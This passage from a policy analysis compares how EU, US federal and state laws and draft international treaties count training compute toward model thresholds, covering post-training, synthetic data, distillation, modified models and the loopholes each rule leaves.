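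The Bureau did not allow the same compute to count twice, a point that the European Commission's annex leaves open. If model A helps to train models B and C, and both help to train model D, the compute used to train A counts once toward D's total. A treaty could adopt this rule almost word for word, and it would also settle most cases of merged models that share a base.

### Exceptions and loose drafting

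The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted models built on published weights, up to a limit on additional training. The control list set that limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher, but the introduction to the same document gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25. The wording was also "more than" 10^26 in the introduction and "10^26 or more" in the list. The list is the part with legal force, and hardly any run will land exactly on 10^26, but the gap of 5 × 10^24 operations between the two exemption figures is five times MIRI's proposed cap.

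A further exception allowed the licensing threshold to rise whenever someone published a stronger model. A model did not need a licence if its developer had used fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model. The Bureau added that the threshold should not fall as methods improved, so that exporters could rely on it. A rising threshold made sense for an export control, because nobody gains much from stealing a model weaker than one they can download. Under a training cap, the same rule would tie everyone's limit to the most powerful published model.

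The export control statute let the Bureau issue the rule before asking for comments. The Bureau set the comment deadline for 15 May 2025, the day exporters were due to start complying. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. No exporter had to carry out the ten per cent test, and the Bureau never published a reply to anyone who found the test unclear.

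### Did a prohibition bring a stricter count?

One agency reused the reporting phrase and the other replaced it.

| Instrument | Figure (operations) | Who has to act | Fine-tuning | Synthetic data | Training of a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Developer reports | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Commerce proposal | More than 10^26 | Developer reports | Counts as training, perhaps as a separate run | Not specified | Not specified |
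| Treasury rule | More than 10^23 (notice); more than 10^25, or 10^24 for biological data (ban) | Investor notifies or stays out | Not specified in the threshold | Not specified in the threshold | Not specified in the threshold |
| Export control | 10^26 or more | Exporter needs a licence | Counts | Counts if unpublished and above 10% | Counts if its weights are also unpublished |

Treasury made its ban stricter by choosing a lower threshold, but left the definition of the count as loose as it had been for reports. It could do so partly because investors see a developer's records only if the developer shares them. Detailed technical notes would have been little use to a fund manager whose only evidence was a promise in a contract. Exporters of model weights are often the developers and can check their own logs, so a detailed rule was worth writing for them. The difference between the agencies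 probably owes more to who had to do the counting than to whether the rule required a report or imposed a ban.

Like the export control, a cap on training would apply to people who have training logs, so the export control is the better template for the cap's wording. But the export control's strictest provision depends on records that the exporter may not have. If the teacher is another company's commercial model, the exporter would usually not know how much compute was used to train it. The Bureau's notes do not allow for estimates as the EU's 30% margin does, so an exporter whose supplier refused to answer would have had to ask the Bureau to classify the model, or guess.

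## What do the US state laws define, and what do they leave open?

California, New York and Illinois have statutes that define a model by its training compute. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, the most advanced general models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a rewritten version in March 2026, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. These laws require developers to publish or report information, and none limits model size.

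Legislators took the figure of 10^26 and much of the wording from Biden's revoked executive order. They added a rule about which training counts toward the total. The rule is the same in all three states, so most of what follows about California also applies to New York and Illinois.

### The Californian definition, phrase by phrase

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total must include compute for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

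This means a developer has to add post-training compute to pre-training compute, which settles the question that the Commerce Department's reporting proposal left open. Most of the other phrases are less clear.

To count as a foundation model, a system must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably not qualify at any size, and legislators did not copy the order's lower figure for biological data. Under a cap, a developer could claim that its training data was not broad enough to qualify, and an inspector who could only monitor the chips would be unable to check that claim.

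California's law counts integer operations, so a developer cannot lower its count by switching number formats. But the law does not specify whether a multiply-accumulate is one operation or two, which the US Commerce Department had specified in its proposal.

The statute refers to "the original training run" in the singular. If a developer abandons a run after 4 × 10^25 operations and starts again, the abandoned run probably does not count toward the total because it did not produce the model. A model merged from two others has two original runs, and the statute has no rule for that case.

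In legal drafting, "include" usually introduces an incomplete list, so a court could add other kinds of compute to the total. The most important candidate is synthetic data, which SB 53 does not mention. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and runs a larger model for another 10^25 to write private training text. Counting the operations used to write that text raises the total from 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, could argue that the developer trained the model "using" all of that computing power. The developer could answer that everything on the legislators' list is something done to the model itself, and that legislators could easily have named synthetic data, as the EU's recital and the federal export control had done before the vote. The developer probably has the slightly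 better argument, but neither side could be confident of winning.

The compute a model uses to write text during its own reinforcement learning clearly counts, because the statute includes compute for reinforcement learning and a model cannot learn from its answers without producing them. If the same chips did the same work for another purpose, that compute would not clearly count.

The statute does not define "material" either. The word "other" suggests that legislators saw any amount of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning as material, but a developer could argue that a minor fine-tuning run is not. This rarely matters at a threshold of 10^26 operations, because minor runs hardly change the total. It would matter a great deal under MIRI's separate limit on post-training, which is a thousand times lower.

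It is also unclear whether a modification is material because it takes a lot of compute or because it changes what the model can do. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was more specific. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines a "post-training modification" broadly enough to cover giving a model access to tools, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. All of these can make a model more dangerous with almost no training compute, so they would barely change a compute total, however a court read "material".

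### Compute that someone else spent

California's rule on later modifications covers those "the developer applies", but its wording on the original training run does not specify who must have carried it out. If a company downloads a model that someone else trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it slightly, the result is apparently still a frontier model. The company does not become a "frontier developer", though, because that status applies only to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute of their own to meet the threshold. This is sensible in a disclosure law, since the original developer already has to report.

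The two definitions leave a gap when no single developer crosses the threshold. Company A might train a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and sell it to company B, which continues the training with another 5 × 10^25. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. Under a cap, two companies or two countries could deliberately split a run this way. California's law requires a developer to include its affiliates' revenues when determining whether it is large, but has no similar rule for their compute.

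The New York and Illinois laws define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so officials there could probably treat A and B as one developer if the two had planned the split. SB 53's own list of definitions does not include "person".

The New York and Illinois laws have a different limit, which matters more for a treaty. They cover individuals, companies and any other "nongovernmental organization", so they leave out governments that train their own models. A state legislature has little reason to require transparency reports from a foreign ministry of defence, but a cap that binds countries would have to cover such ministries. New York also exempts the state's Empire AI research consortium and academic research at its accredited colleges.

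### The clause on distilled models

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), explicitly covered distillation. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold for distilled models was roughly a fourteenth of the general threshold of 10^26.

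The definition of distillation covered any supervised learning that used a larger model, or the larger model's output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". It set no minimum share of teacher-written data, and the teacher could belong to another company. But developers could not have known whether a student was covered until they had tested the finished model's capabilities. Reinforcement learning with a teacher that only scores answers would arguably have fallen outside "supervised learning". The clause also covered only one generation. If a developer distilled a frontier model and then distilled the result, the second student would not have been covered, since its teacher counted as a frontier model only under the distillation clause.

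The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the whole article, including the distillation clause, and replaced it with a definition modelled on California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states, confirms that the amendment removed both the distillation clause and the cost threshold. A distilled model in any of the three states is now a frontier model only if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations. The teacher model's training does not count, except perhaps if a court reads "include" very broadly.

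| Law | Compute figure (operations) | Cost test for the model | Distilled models | Who has the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | Above $100 million | No separate rule | Anyone who trains such a model |
| New York, RAISE Act, first version | More than 10^26 | Above $100 million | Covered above $5 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models |
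| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | None | No separate rule | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | None | No separate rule | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | None | No separate rule | Developers with revenue above $500 million |

### Where Illinois differs, and when the duties begin

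Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same counting rule as California's law but defines a frontier developer differently. In California and New York, a developer qualifies once it has started a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The Illinois act leaves out the words about intention and covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. One month into a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations, a developer might have used only 5 × 10^25. "Initiates" probably covers that developer, but it could argue that no frontier model exists until the count passes 10^26.

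The Californian wording is better for a cap because an authority could stop the run before it broke the limit. The authority would have to prove what the developer intended, but planning a very large run usually leaves evidence, such as chip reservations and training software settings.

New York and Illinois also use the definition in a conditional prohibition. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, wholly or partly, in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer has to identify itself, its owners and its contacts, and pay a share of the costs or a fee. The New York State Senate's text sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing. A developer that misread the counting rule for a year would owe $365,000 plus the unpaid share or fee, and could then file and continue training. Under a cap,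 filing late would not correct the mistake, because the developer could comply only by not finishing the training run.

### From a cost test to a revenue test

SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million, with lower thresholds for models made by fine-tuning. Developers had to reasonably estimate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips could not claim that its compute was free, and later price changes would not alter a model's status. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written by the bill's supporters, cited the cost test as proof that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have little or nothing new to do.

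The first version of New York's law required developers to count only the cost of the "final training run". People in the field usually use this phrase for the main run that produces the model, as opposed to the experiments before it. Read literally, the phrase could mean the last small round of fine-tuning, which would almost never cost $100 million.

When a model has to pass both a compute test and a dollar test, the higher threshold decides whether it is covered. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to pass $100 million, or about 2.9 × 10^26 if the price of compute halved. SB 1047 would also have raised the dollar figure each year with consumer prices. A state agency could have changed the compute figure but, as Inside Global Tech explains, not the dollar figure. It therefore could never have brought the real threshold below the amount of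 compute that $100 million would buy.

A spending threshold is tolerable in a disclosure law, because the aim is to exempt developers who spend little. In an international cap, it would let everyone train larger models each year as chips got cheaper. An efficient developer could also do more training than a wasteful one on the same budget. Countries would face different limits, since computing power costs more where chips are scarce, unless the parties agreed on one official price and someone kept it up to date. Adding a $100 million threshold to MIRI's proposed cap would make it forbid almost nothing, since a training run at the cap would cost only about $1 million.

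A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly used the same two figures but would have covered a model that passed either one. A cap in this form would be no weaker than a cap on compute alone, but it would also forbid some smaller runs only because they were expensive.

SB 53 has no dollar test for models, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the bill's author regarded 10^26 operations as enough by itself to single out companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Legislators then applied a revenue test to developers instead. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the figure from $100 million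 to meet opponents' concerns. New York and Illinois use the same test. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents.

Revenue is a convenient test for which companies must disclose information, because a company knows last year's revenue before it begins training and a listed company's accounts are public. But a new company with billions from investors may have little or no revenue, and so may a military laboratory. If a treaty exempted developers with low revenue, a government could move its largest training run into a ministry and stay within the rules, though the finished model would be just as dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem when they wrote in their findings that models from smaller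 companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

### Who can settle the open questions

SB 53 has no worked example or technical notes like those from the European Commission and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations on which federal incident-reporting rules can substitute for the state's own, not on how to count training compute. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust the bill's scope by regulation, but the Assembly's analysis lists that power among the provisions that legislators removed. A state department must review the definitions each year, but it can only recommend changes. Unless the legislature amends the text, the meaning of "material" in California depends largely on what developers decide and on how a court rules if the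 attorney general sues one of them.

New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, so as of October 2026 neither state can have enforced its definition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's emergency management agency will administer that state's law in consultation with the attorney general. Independent auditors will start work there in 2028. They will see developers' unredacted documents, but their task is to check compliance with the safety framework and reporting duties. A developer that wrongly thinks it is below the threshold will not hire an auditor.

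The disclosures may not reveal how developers count training compute. A transparency report must give a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but none of the three laws requires it to include compute. Outsiders disagree about whether any model is above the threshold. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, wrote that no current model met California's threshold, which it put several orders of magnitude above existing models. The gap cannot be that large, since Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was within a factor of three of the threshold. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, counts a handful of models above 10^26 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

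New York's new office for the RAISE Act, within the state's Department of Financial Services, is best placed to produce an official interpretation. It may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the law, and it decides what developers must put in their disclosure statements, so it could ask each developer for its total training compute and how it calculated that figure.

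## What do draft treaties count against their caps?

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted in 2023 by Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture, would have states ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. Both figures refer to "the compute required to develop" a system. The draft defines compute as the processing power and other electronic resources used to train, validate, deploy and run AI, and a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. The treaty's articles do not list what a developer should include in the count or leave out.

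The word "required" is ambiguous. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that a more efficient company could have trained with 8 × 10^23. The model is illegal if "required" means the compute the developer used, but legal if it means the least compute that would have been enough. Under the second reading, other illegal models would become legal as methods improved. Miotti is very unlikely to have meant this, since he expected states to lower the thresholds as methods improved. His definition of compute also mentions validation, so a state could argue that compute used to test a model counts, although the European Commission excludes it.

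Miotti would have banned possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them, so anyone who had downloaded Llama 3.1 405B would have had to delete it. States would also have needed to work out the training compute of every existing large model, including models whose makers had published no figures.

Later proposals set very different caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI treaties, compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. The cap is 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft, 10^25 in a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in one by Aguirre and another by Miotti. Miotti's is presumably later than his 2023 proposal, which set the cap a thousand times lower. Aguirre's and Miotti's proposals also limit the speed of computing clusters. Only MIRI's has a separate cap on post-training.

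### How MIRI's draft defines training

Scher and colleagues published MIRI's draft in November 2025. Two of its definitions together serve as a counting rule. FLOP measures the scale of training by the number of mathematical operations done, adjusted for number format. A training run is "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by the usual gradient-based methods or by another kind of search or learning. The draft's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play.

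One draft treaty defines pre-training as the run that first optimises a model's parameters on large datasets, before anyone adapts the model to a particular task. Post-training is any run after that. Article IV forbids "any training run" above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 need prior approval.

The European Commission counts the compute that contributed to a finished model, whereas Scher and colleagues count the compute used by any process that optimises parameters. Their cap therefore covers runs that the developer abandons, as the US Commerce Department's reporting proposal would have, with the same advantage for inspectors.

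MIRI's draft counts "operations done", which probably makes its count higher than the EU's in one respect. The Commission leaves out work that a developer repeats to save memory, but MIRI's draft seems to include it because the chips have done those operations. Repeating the whole forward pass adds a third to the total, which would turn a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP into one of almost 1.07 × 10^24. A developer with plenty of memory could then legally train a larger model than a developer without it.

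Scher and colleagues do not specify whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two, but their formula for chip capacity treats it as two. Negotiators could copy that into the definition of FLOP with a few words.

When a model writes text during its own reinforcement learning, the compute used almost certainly counts, because writing that text is part of the process that optimises the model's parameters. But when another model writes the text beforehand, this does not optimise any model's parameters, and the articles on definitions and training do not mention synthetic data or distillation. The closest term they use is "data generation", which appears in a list of methods used to make frontier models.

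They also have no rule that adds separate runs together, with one partial exception. The definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which a developer trains many models with different settings to find the best ones. Suppose a developer trains 200 small models this way with 6 × 10^21 FLOP each. Each would be too small to need approval, but the whole search takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and would be illegal. Scher and colleagues do not say how large "large-scale" is, so the developer might claim that the runs were 200 separate experiments.

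### The reasons for the figures

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the aim is for the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. Scaling laws do not show how much compute this aim allows, because they predict loss, which is hard to translate into abilities, and hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI describes its cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

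The cap sits slightly below the compute of some models that were near the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin for better algorithms, because by one estimate the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. That margin may be too small. MIRI imagined that the agreement would take effect one to two years later. After two years at that rate, a run at the cap would match a run of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods, which is more than any of the three models used. MIRI concedes that models at the cap may be much more capable by then, and thinks the recent trend is faster than a factor of three a year. The draft restricts research into better training methods, but only once it is in force.

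The lower cap of 10^23 exists because of models that are already public. Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using weights they have downloaded, but can prevent large modifications to them.

MIRI wanted monitoring to begin at a level that hobbyists would not cross by accident, and chose 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach it. Models of that size had appeared harmless so far, and by watching runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's technical body could notice if algorithms were still improving despite the research ban. MIRI gave little weight to how easily inspectors could spot a forbidden run, though it notes that 1,000 chips performing 10^24 operations are much less noticeable than 100,000 performing 10^26.

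MIRI kept all three figures in its 2026 summary. It also admits, in its post on the thresholds, that counting FLOP still involves technical ambiguities and that the thresholds still need precise definitions.

### Models from before the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Their draft agreement would let people keep using these models, but Miotti's would not. Scher's draft classes any further training of a model "created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training, so each new run could use up to 10^23 FLOP.

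If an EU-style total counted the compute already used to train these older models, all of them would be over the cap, and even a tiny amount of fine-tuning would be illegal. Negotiators could avoid this by starting each model's total at zero on the day the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues do not discuss that option and may not have considered it, since their notes sometimes describe the limit as if it were already a total for each model.

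The definition of the post-training cap is also broader than its purpose requires. Scher and colleagues say in their notes that they mean the cap to apply to models from before the agreement, but the definition mentions those models only as an example. Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP and post-trains it with 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about a third of the main cap, but on a literal reading the post-training would be illegal.

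The developer could try to avoid the lower limit by calling the second stage pre-training. The draft's definition of pre-training includes reinforcement learning if it comes before the model is adapted to a task or subject. General training in reasoning might therefore qualify, and its limit would then be ten times higher. An inspector who knew only what the chips had done could not tell which label was right.

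Another gap concerns models that are partway through pre-training on the day the agreement takes effect. Such a model might count as "created before", in which case the developer may use only another 10^23 FLOP on it. Otherwise the run may go on to 10^24 FLOP, and it is unclear whether the operations from before that day count toward that limit.

### One model under four counting rules

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6PD formula this takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are private text, written by a different model with 100 billion parameters, and writing them took

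2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Post-training then takes 9 × 10^22.

Under MIRI's draft, each of the developer's two training runs uses 90% of its own limit and the text generation is not a training run, so the model is legal. Under the EU's rule, the total would be 1.19 × 10^24, which is 19% over MIRI's cap of 10^24. The table applies other domestic counting rules to the same model, as if each had that cap.

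| Counting rule | What goes into the count | Count (FLOP) | Above 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Each run alone | 9.0 × 10^23 for pre-training; 9.0 × 10^22 for post-training, with a cap of 10^23 | No |
| California, on the more natural reading | Pre-training and post-training | 9.9 × 10^23 | No |
| US export control on weights | Pre-training and post-training; the synthetic text is only 6% of the training operations, so it adds nothing | 9.9 × 10^23 | No |
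| European Commission | Pre-training, post-training and the writing of private text | 1.19 × 10^24 | Yes |

This model exceeds the cap only if the compute used to generate its synthetic data is added to that of the two runs. If pre-training had taken 9.5 × 10^23 instead, the two runs alone would have exceeded it, at 1.04 × 10^24. Negotiators could therefore fix either the separate counting of runs or the omission of synthetic data and leave the other in place.

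An excess of 19% is small compared with the uncertainty in MIRI's cap, and it equals about two months of algorithmic progress if algorithms improve threefold each year. But the draft does not limit the excess. The developer could use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to write and filter its text, or ten times that, and both runs would stay under their limits.

The developer may not need a monitored data centre for this step, because the draft requires monitoring only for clusters larger than 16 H100s. By Scher and colleagues' own estimate, 16 H100s perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, so a cluster of that size could generate the trillion tokens in about five months.

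### Approval as a second check

The developer in this example would still need permission to train. Both of its runs are above 10^22 FLOP, so before each one its government must give the treaty's technical body all the training code and data, with an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be present at the facility, and each side must approve in writing. This is a large change from domestic law. The EU and US thresholds rely on compute figures that developers report themselves (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

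The inspectors would see the trillion synthetic tokens and could refuse the run. They may also require it to use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body could leave text from stronger models off that list. Another article restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds. These powers could stop a developer from using synthetic data to get around the cap, but they all depend on somebody's judgement, so a developer could not tell from the figures alone whether its run would go ahead.

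*Article IV*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, has a weaker version of the approval rule. The figures are the same, but no inspector has to sign. If the international agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer has approval, unless the agency has asked for more time. An overworked agency might let a run like this one through without looking at the data.

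A state that objected afterwards could cite the notes to the definitions, where Scher and colleagues describe the thresholds as limits on "the total operations used to train an AI". The company's government would cite Article IV, which refers to "any training run". The dispute would go to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, and which apparently must agree unanimously to find a violation. Either government could protect its own companies by insisting on the narrower reading. The EU has a court that can settle what "cumulative" means, but under this draft an unclear counting rule could stay unclear for as long as either government benefited from it.

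### What the draft takes from domestic law

Scher and colleagues borrowed some definitions from American sources, but not the one for training compute, which overlaps only partly with domestic rules. They adapted their definition of AI from a whistleblower bill by US senator Chuck Grassley, and it is so broad that they suggest narrowing it to exclude spellcheckers. They measure chip capacity in Total Processing Performance, the metric used in US export controls.

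| Question | Domestic rules | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Does post-training count? | Yes in the EU, the export control and the three states | Yes, with its own lower cap |
| Are the stages added together? | Yes in the same rules | No rule |
| Do abandoned runs count? | Not in the EU; yes in the Commerce proposal | Yes |
| Does writing synthetic data count? | In the EU if the data is private; in the export control if it is also more than 10% | No rule |
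| Does a teacher's training count towards the student? | Only in the export control, if the teacher is private | No; the teacher's training is a separate run |
| Which models? | General-purpose or foundation models in the EU and the states | Any AI, with a power to grant exemptions |
| Who must comply? | Companies and other developers; New York and Illinois leave out governments | States, and everyone in their jurisdiction |
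| May the developer estimate? | Yes in the EU, within 30% | An estimate before the run, with no stated margin |

The draft covers governments and narrow models, which the state laws leave out. It also covers reward models, since training one counts as a training run.

Scher and colleagues expected negotiators to put many details in annexes, just as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty leaves inspection procedures to separate agreements. They marked several subjects for annexes, including the exact definition of an AI chip and the monitoring of approved runs, but not how to count operations, perhaps because they considered the number of operations "relatively easy to define and measure".

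### Proposals from governments

No government appears to have proposed a numerical cap on training compute by the end of November 2026. In September, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow development of the most advanced models. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted America to stay ahead of China, and that Amodei conceded that a limit the two countries could verify might be out of reach.

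Governments have instead turned to other quantities. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on foreign data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a chip exporter needs a licence above a limit equal to the computing power of about 750 H100s. This restricts the companies' computing speed rather than their total compute. At Scher and colleagues' assumed speed, 750 H100s would reach MIRI's cap in just over two weeks.

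China has proposed restrictions on AI technology exports based partly on model size. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the restrictions would apply to models trained on sensitive data that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. An inspector can count parameters from the model's files but cannot determine training compute from them. But the parameter count doesn't show how long the developer trained the model, and the proposal would not limit training within China.

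*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a private proposal, would have each company log all its chip use in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), sort it by type of work, and reduce the share that goes to making AI more capable. In an illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%. The proposal avoids the question of which operations belong to which model. Generating synthetic data for a new model would presumably fall within the share to be reduced, whichever run used the data, but someone would have to decide what counts as making AI more capable.

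In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed to remove the compute thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations from its ban on investment in Chinese AI, and to prohibit covered investments in any company there that develops any AI system. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's reason, that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient" to identify advanced models. An investor could comply with the proposed rule without counting operations, by investing elsewhere. A treaty that dropped its thresholds in the same way would have to ban all training, including the small runs that MIRI's draft does not restrict.

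## Which training runs are added together, and when does a changed model count as new?

A treaty with a numerical cap needs a unit, meaning the thing whose training compute the parties add up. Negotiators could choose among at least four:

- a single training run;
- a model over its life, with every run that shaped its present weights;
- a family, meaning a base model and all the versions that anyone has made from it;
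- a developer, meaning the compute that one organisation has used itself, without the compute behind weights it got from others.

The choice of counting rule matters mainly when a company keeps updating a model, or when other organisations download the weights and continue the training.

### The EU's life-cycle rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins when the large pre-training run starts. Anything the same provider, or someone working on its behalf, develops from that run counts as the same model, whether before or after release. The Commission defined "model" this broadly because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

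Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and updates it every three months with another 5 × 10^23. The fourth update brings the total to the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the fifth takes it over, 15 months after pre-training. In the EU, the company would then have to notify the Commission. Under a cap at that level, it would have to stop updating the model, even to repair a safety flaw, and train a replacement from scratch. The replacement's count would start at zero, because a new large pre-training run begins a new life cycle.

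Erben and colleagues think the concept of a discrete model is becoming blurred. Companies such as OpenAI update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified old one, and continuous training makes it equally hard to say what a single run is. Their counting rule avoids part of the problem by adding up the compute that ends up in one set of parameters and, as with merged models, counting a shared base once.

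They would also add together the training compute of text and image models that a developer fuses into one. But they would not do this for an ensemble, in which software sends each question to the model that handles it best, because no parameters change and an ensemble, they argue, typically has no abilities its members lack. This is reasonable for a disclosure law, but under a cap it would let a developer train ten specialised models just below the limit and sell them as one product.

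### When another organisation changes the model

The European Commission has a separate rule for a "downstream modifier", an organisation that changes somebody else's model. The modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 10^24 FLOP.

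The Commission made the test relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. By the 6PD formula, training on a trillion extra tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and 2.4 × 10^24 for one with 400 billion. A fixed threshold between those two figures would apply to the second developer but not the first, although both had trained on the same data.

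A modifier that becomes a provider usually must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the duties, including notification.

Many modifiers will not know how much compute the original took. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

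| Original model | Threshold it replaces the unknown figure with (FLOP) | Modifier becomes a provider above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose with systemic risk | 10^25 | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other general-purpose models | 10^23 | About 3.3 × 10^22 |

The fallback for general-purpose models is a third of a threshold that has already changed once. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, the consultation text proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which would have made the fallback only 3.3 × 10^21. Most models in each class took more compute to train than the threshold for that class, so the fallback is normally stricter than the main rule. A modifier therefore gains little by not asking how much compute the original model took.

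When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to pass the one-third test, but some now pass it by a wide margin. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, admitted that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (eWeek, 2026) reports a Cursor vice-president as saying that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute. Cursor would then have used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the EU's threshold. *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (The Decoder, 2026) reports the same remark as a quarter of the pre-training, which would make Cursor's share of the total less certain. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share at 85% for Composer 2.5, which was released in May on the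 same base.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap for modifications that use just under a third of the original compute. Suppose a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 8 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold for systemic risk. But the modifier has used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider, and the original provider's total is still 8 × 10^24. On the wording of the guidelines, nobody seems to have a duty to notify the Commission. The Commission could designate the model, but it would first have to learn that the model existed.

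### California's fixed figure

Under the California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), fine-tuning a covered model would have produced another covered model if it met two fixed thresholds: at least 3 × 10^25 operations and a compute cost of more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so fine-tuning that met the compute threshold would usually have met the cost threshold too.

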